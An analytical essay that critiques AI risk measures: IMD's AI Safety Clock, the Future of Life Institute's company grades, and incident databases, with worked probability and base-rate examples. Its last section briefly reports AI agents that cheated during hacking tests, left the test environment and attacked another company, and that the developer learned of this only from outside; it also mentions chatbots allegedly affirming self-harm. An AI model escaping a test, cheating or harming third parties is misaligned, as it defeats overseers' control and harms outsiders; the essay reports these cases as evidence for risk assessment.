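According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the school considers three dimensions of AI: sophistication (how well AI reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it can work without people), and execution (how much it can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). IMD also considers laws and companies' own safety policies, which it thinks could slow the clock or turn it back. A software dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and IMD combines this material with its own research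 and experts' opinions.

| Date | Minutes to midnight |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 |
| December 2024 | 26 |
| September 2025 | 20 |
| March 2026 | 18 |

The December 2024 move followed advances in AI agents and open-source models and closer work between AI companies and the defence sector, according to IMD (2024). The four-minute jump in September 2025 was the largest so far, according to IMD (2025). The latest setting dates from 16 March 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. IMD (2026) attributed it to the release of four leading models within 25 days, the spread of agents through ordinary business software, and the use of AI in robots, infrastructure and weapons. It also mentioned a widening gap between Europe, which had begun enforcing its AI law, and the United States, which was trying to block state laws.

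IMD publishes no weights for its dimensions or for regulation, so a reader can't tell how many minutes the new agents added, or whether European enforcement took any off. Two people with the same dashboard could easily set the clock differently. The article announcing the March setting also covers job cuts at the payments company Block and large orders for computer chips, and it is not clear how much either has to do with AI escaping human control.

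IMD also does not define a minute on the clock as a period of time or an amount of probability, and it says that it isn't predicting when uncontrolled AI will arrive. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, but extending that pace to midnight, in about August 2028, would therefore not produce a meaningful date. Because the clock draws on news, a widely reported event could influence it more than an equally serious one that few outlets cover, unless the experts correct for this.

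Every setting of the clock in the table is closer to midnight than the one before. This would be odd if the settings represented a belief about danger, because a belief should sometimes fall, and someone who can predict that theirs will rise should already have raised it. In the earlier example, someone who gave the hypothesis a 20% probability should also have put the probability of a breach within the year at 20% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). A breach should have raised their probability for the hypothesis to 60%, and a year without one should have lowered it to 10%. The average of these, weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of the two results, is the original 20%.

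IMD could answer that the clock tracks the progress of AI, which seldom goes backwards. Progress is reasonable to track, and most of the evidence IMD cites for the March setting is about progress. But progress in AI is not the same as danger from it, and readers will probably take the clock as a measure of danger.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a different kind of index that grades companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI. The July edition, the fourth, uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and the harm that a company's products already cause. Seven outside experts studied the evidence on nine companies and graded each company in every area.

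| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute averages the experts' judgements, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can therefore read the evidence but can't recompute a score. Letter grades also make small differences look bigger. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ stands for, so the lower grade alone doesn't show that the company got much worse.

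Incidents affect these grades. The July edition has a new indicator for how companies handle harm that their AI caused or allegedly caused, and another indicator covers whether they report serious incidents to governments. An advantage of grading is that a company can improve its standing on one indicator by disclosing its incidents, whereas disclosure only makes it look worse in a simple count. A weakness is that companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which shows openness towards the institute more than safety.

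A high grade doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. The companies with the best procedures may also make the most capable models, which could pose the greatest danger. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades also don't cover the Hugging Face breach or the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

### Why a field-wide total is not one model's risk

Stanford HAI gives three examples of incidents from 2025. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic language and praised Hitler. In March, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke about swindlers who had used deepfake videos of him to win the trust of fans, mostly older women, and get money from them. In August, criminals used AI tools to make fake websites of the bankrupt American retailer Joann Fabrics and collected customers' card details. Only the first example names an AI product. The other two count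 equally toward a yearly total, but they provide no evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra or any other particular model is dangerous.

Even if every entry named a model, the total would not show how risky any one model is. Suppose Model A handles 90 million runs a year and causes one incident per million, while Model B handles 10 million and causes ten per million. Together they cause 190 incidents, or 1.9 per million runs. Model A's rate is about half this average, and Model B's is more than five times as high as the average. If customers moved from Model B to Model A, the total would fall even though neither model had become safer.

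A newly released model has had little time to cause incidents, so its incident record will be nearly empty even if it is dangerous. Test results and the records of similar models are much better evidence of its risk. The total number of incidents across all models may still help someone estimate how much harm AI does, which developers' ratings don't measure.

### Harms that tests before release miss

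The best argument for incident databases is that they record harm that pre-release tests missed or could not have found. Grok's outburst, for example, came shortly after an xAI update relaxed the chatbot's filters. Tests of the earlier version could not have predicted it because customers were no longer using that version.

In other cases the AI works as its makers intended, but someone misuses it, as when a criminal uses a program that makes convincing videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. One woman who was deceived this way nearly divorced her husband and planned to travel across the country to meet the impostor. A tester could measure how realistic the videos are, but would find it very hard to predict how a lonely viewer would respond to months of deception.

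The Future of Life Institute also describes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed people's self-harm before their suicides. Courts have yet to decide many of these claims, and the database would record them as allegations. If they are true, the harm came from a relationship between a particular person and a chatbot, which single test questions are unlikely to reproduce. Such harm also falls outside OpenAI's three tracked categories, so a model could contribute to these deaths without a change in its capability levels.

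Even the breaches during tests support the argument, because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability, not whether the agents would leave the test. According to Tang, the report on the Hugging Face breach disclosed that the agents had cheated before, but this came to light only after they had harmed another company. OpenAI had its own agents' records but still learned of the attack from outside.

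Atherton and McGregor expect incident databases to underrepresent harm inside private organisations, to marginalised groups, and in places with little press freedom. A developer's own records may reveal incidents that never reached the news, as Anthropic's did.

An incident database can still show that a kind of harm is possible, because one well-documented case is enough, though estimating how often the harm happens requires data on exposure. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that hundreds of agents would not organise an attack on another company during a test. Since the Hugging Face breach, a risk assessment that leaves out this possibility is incomplete, whether the database counts the breach once or 700 times.
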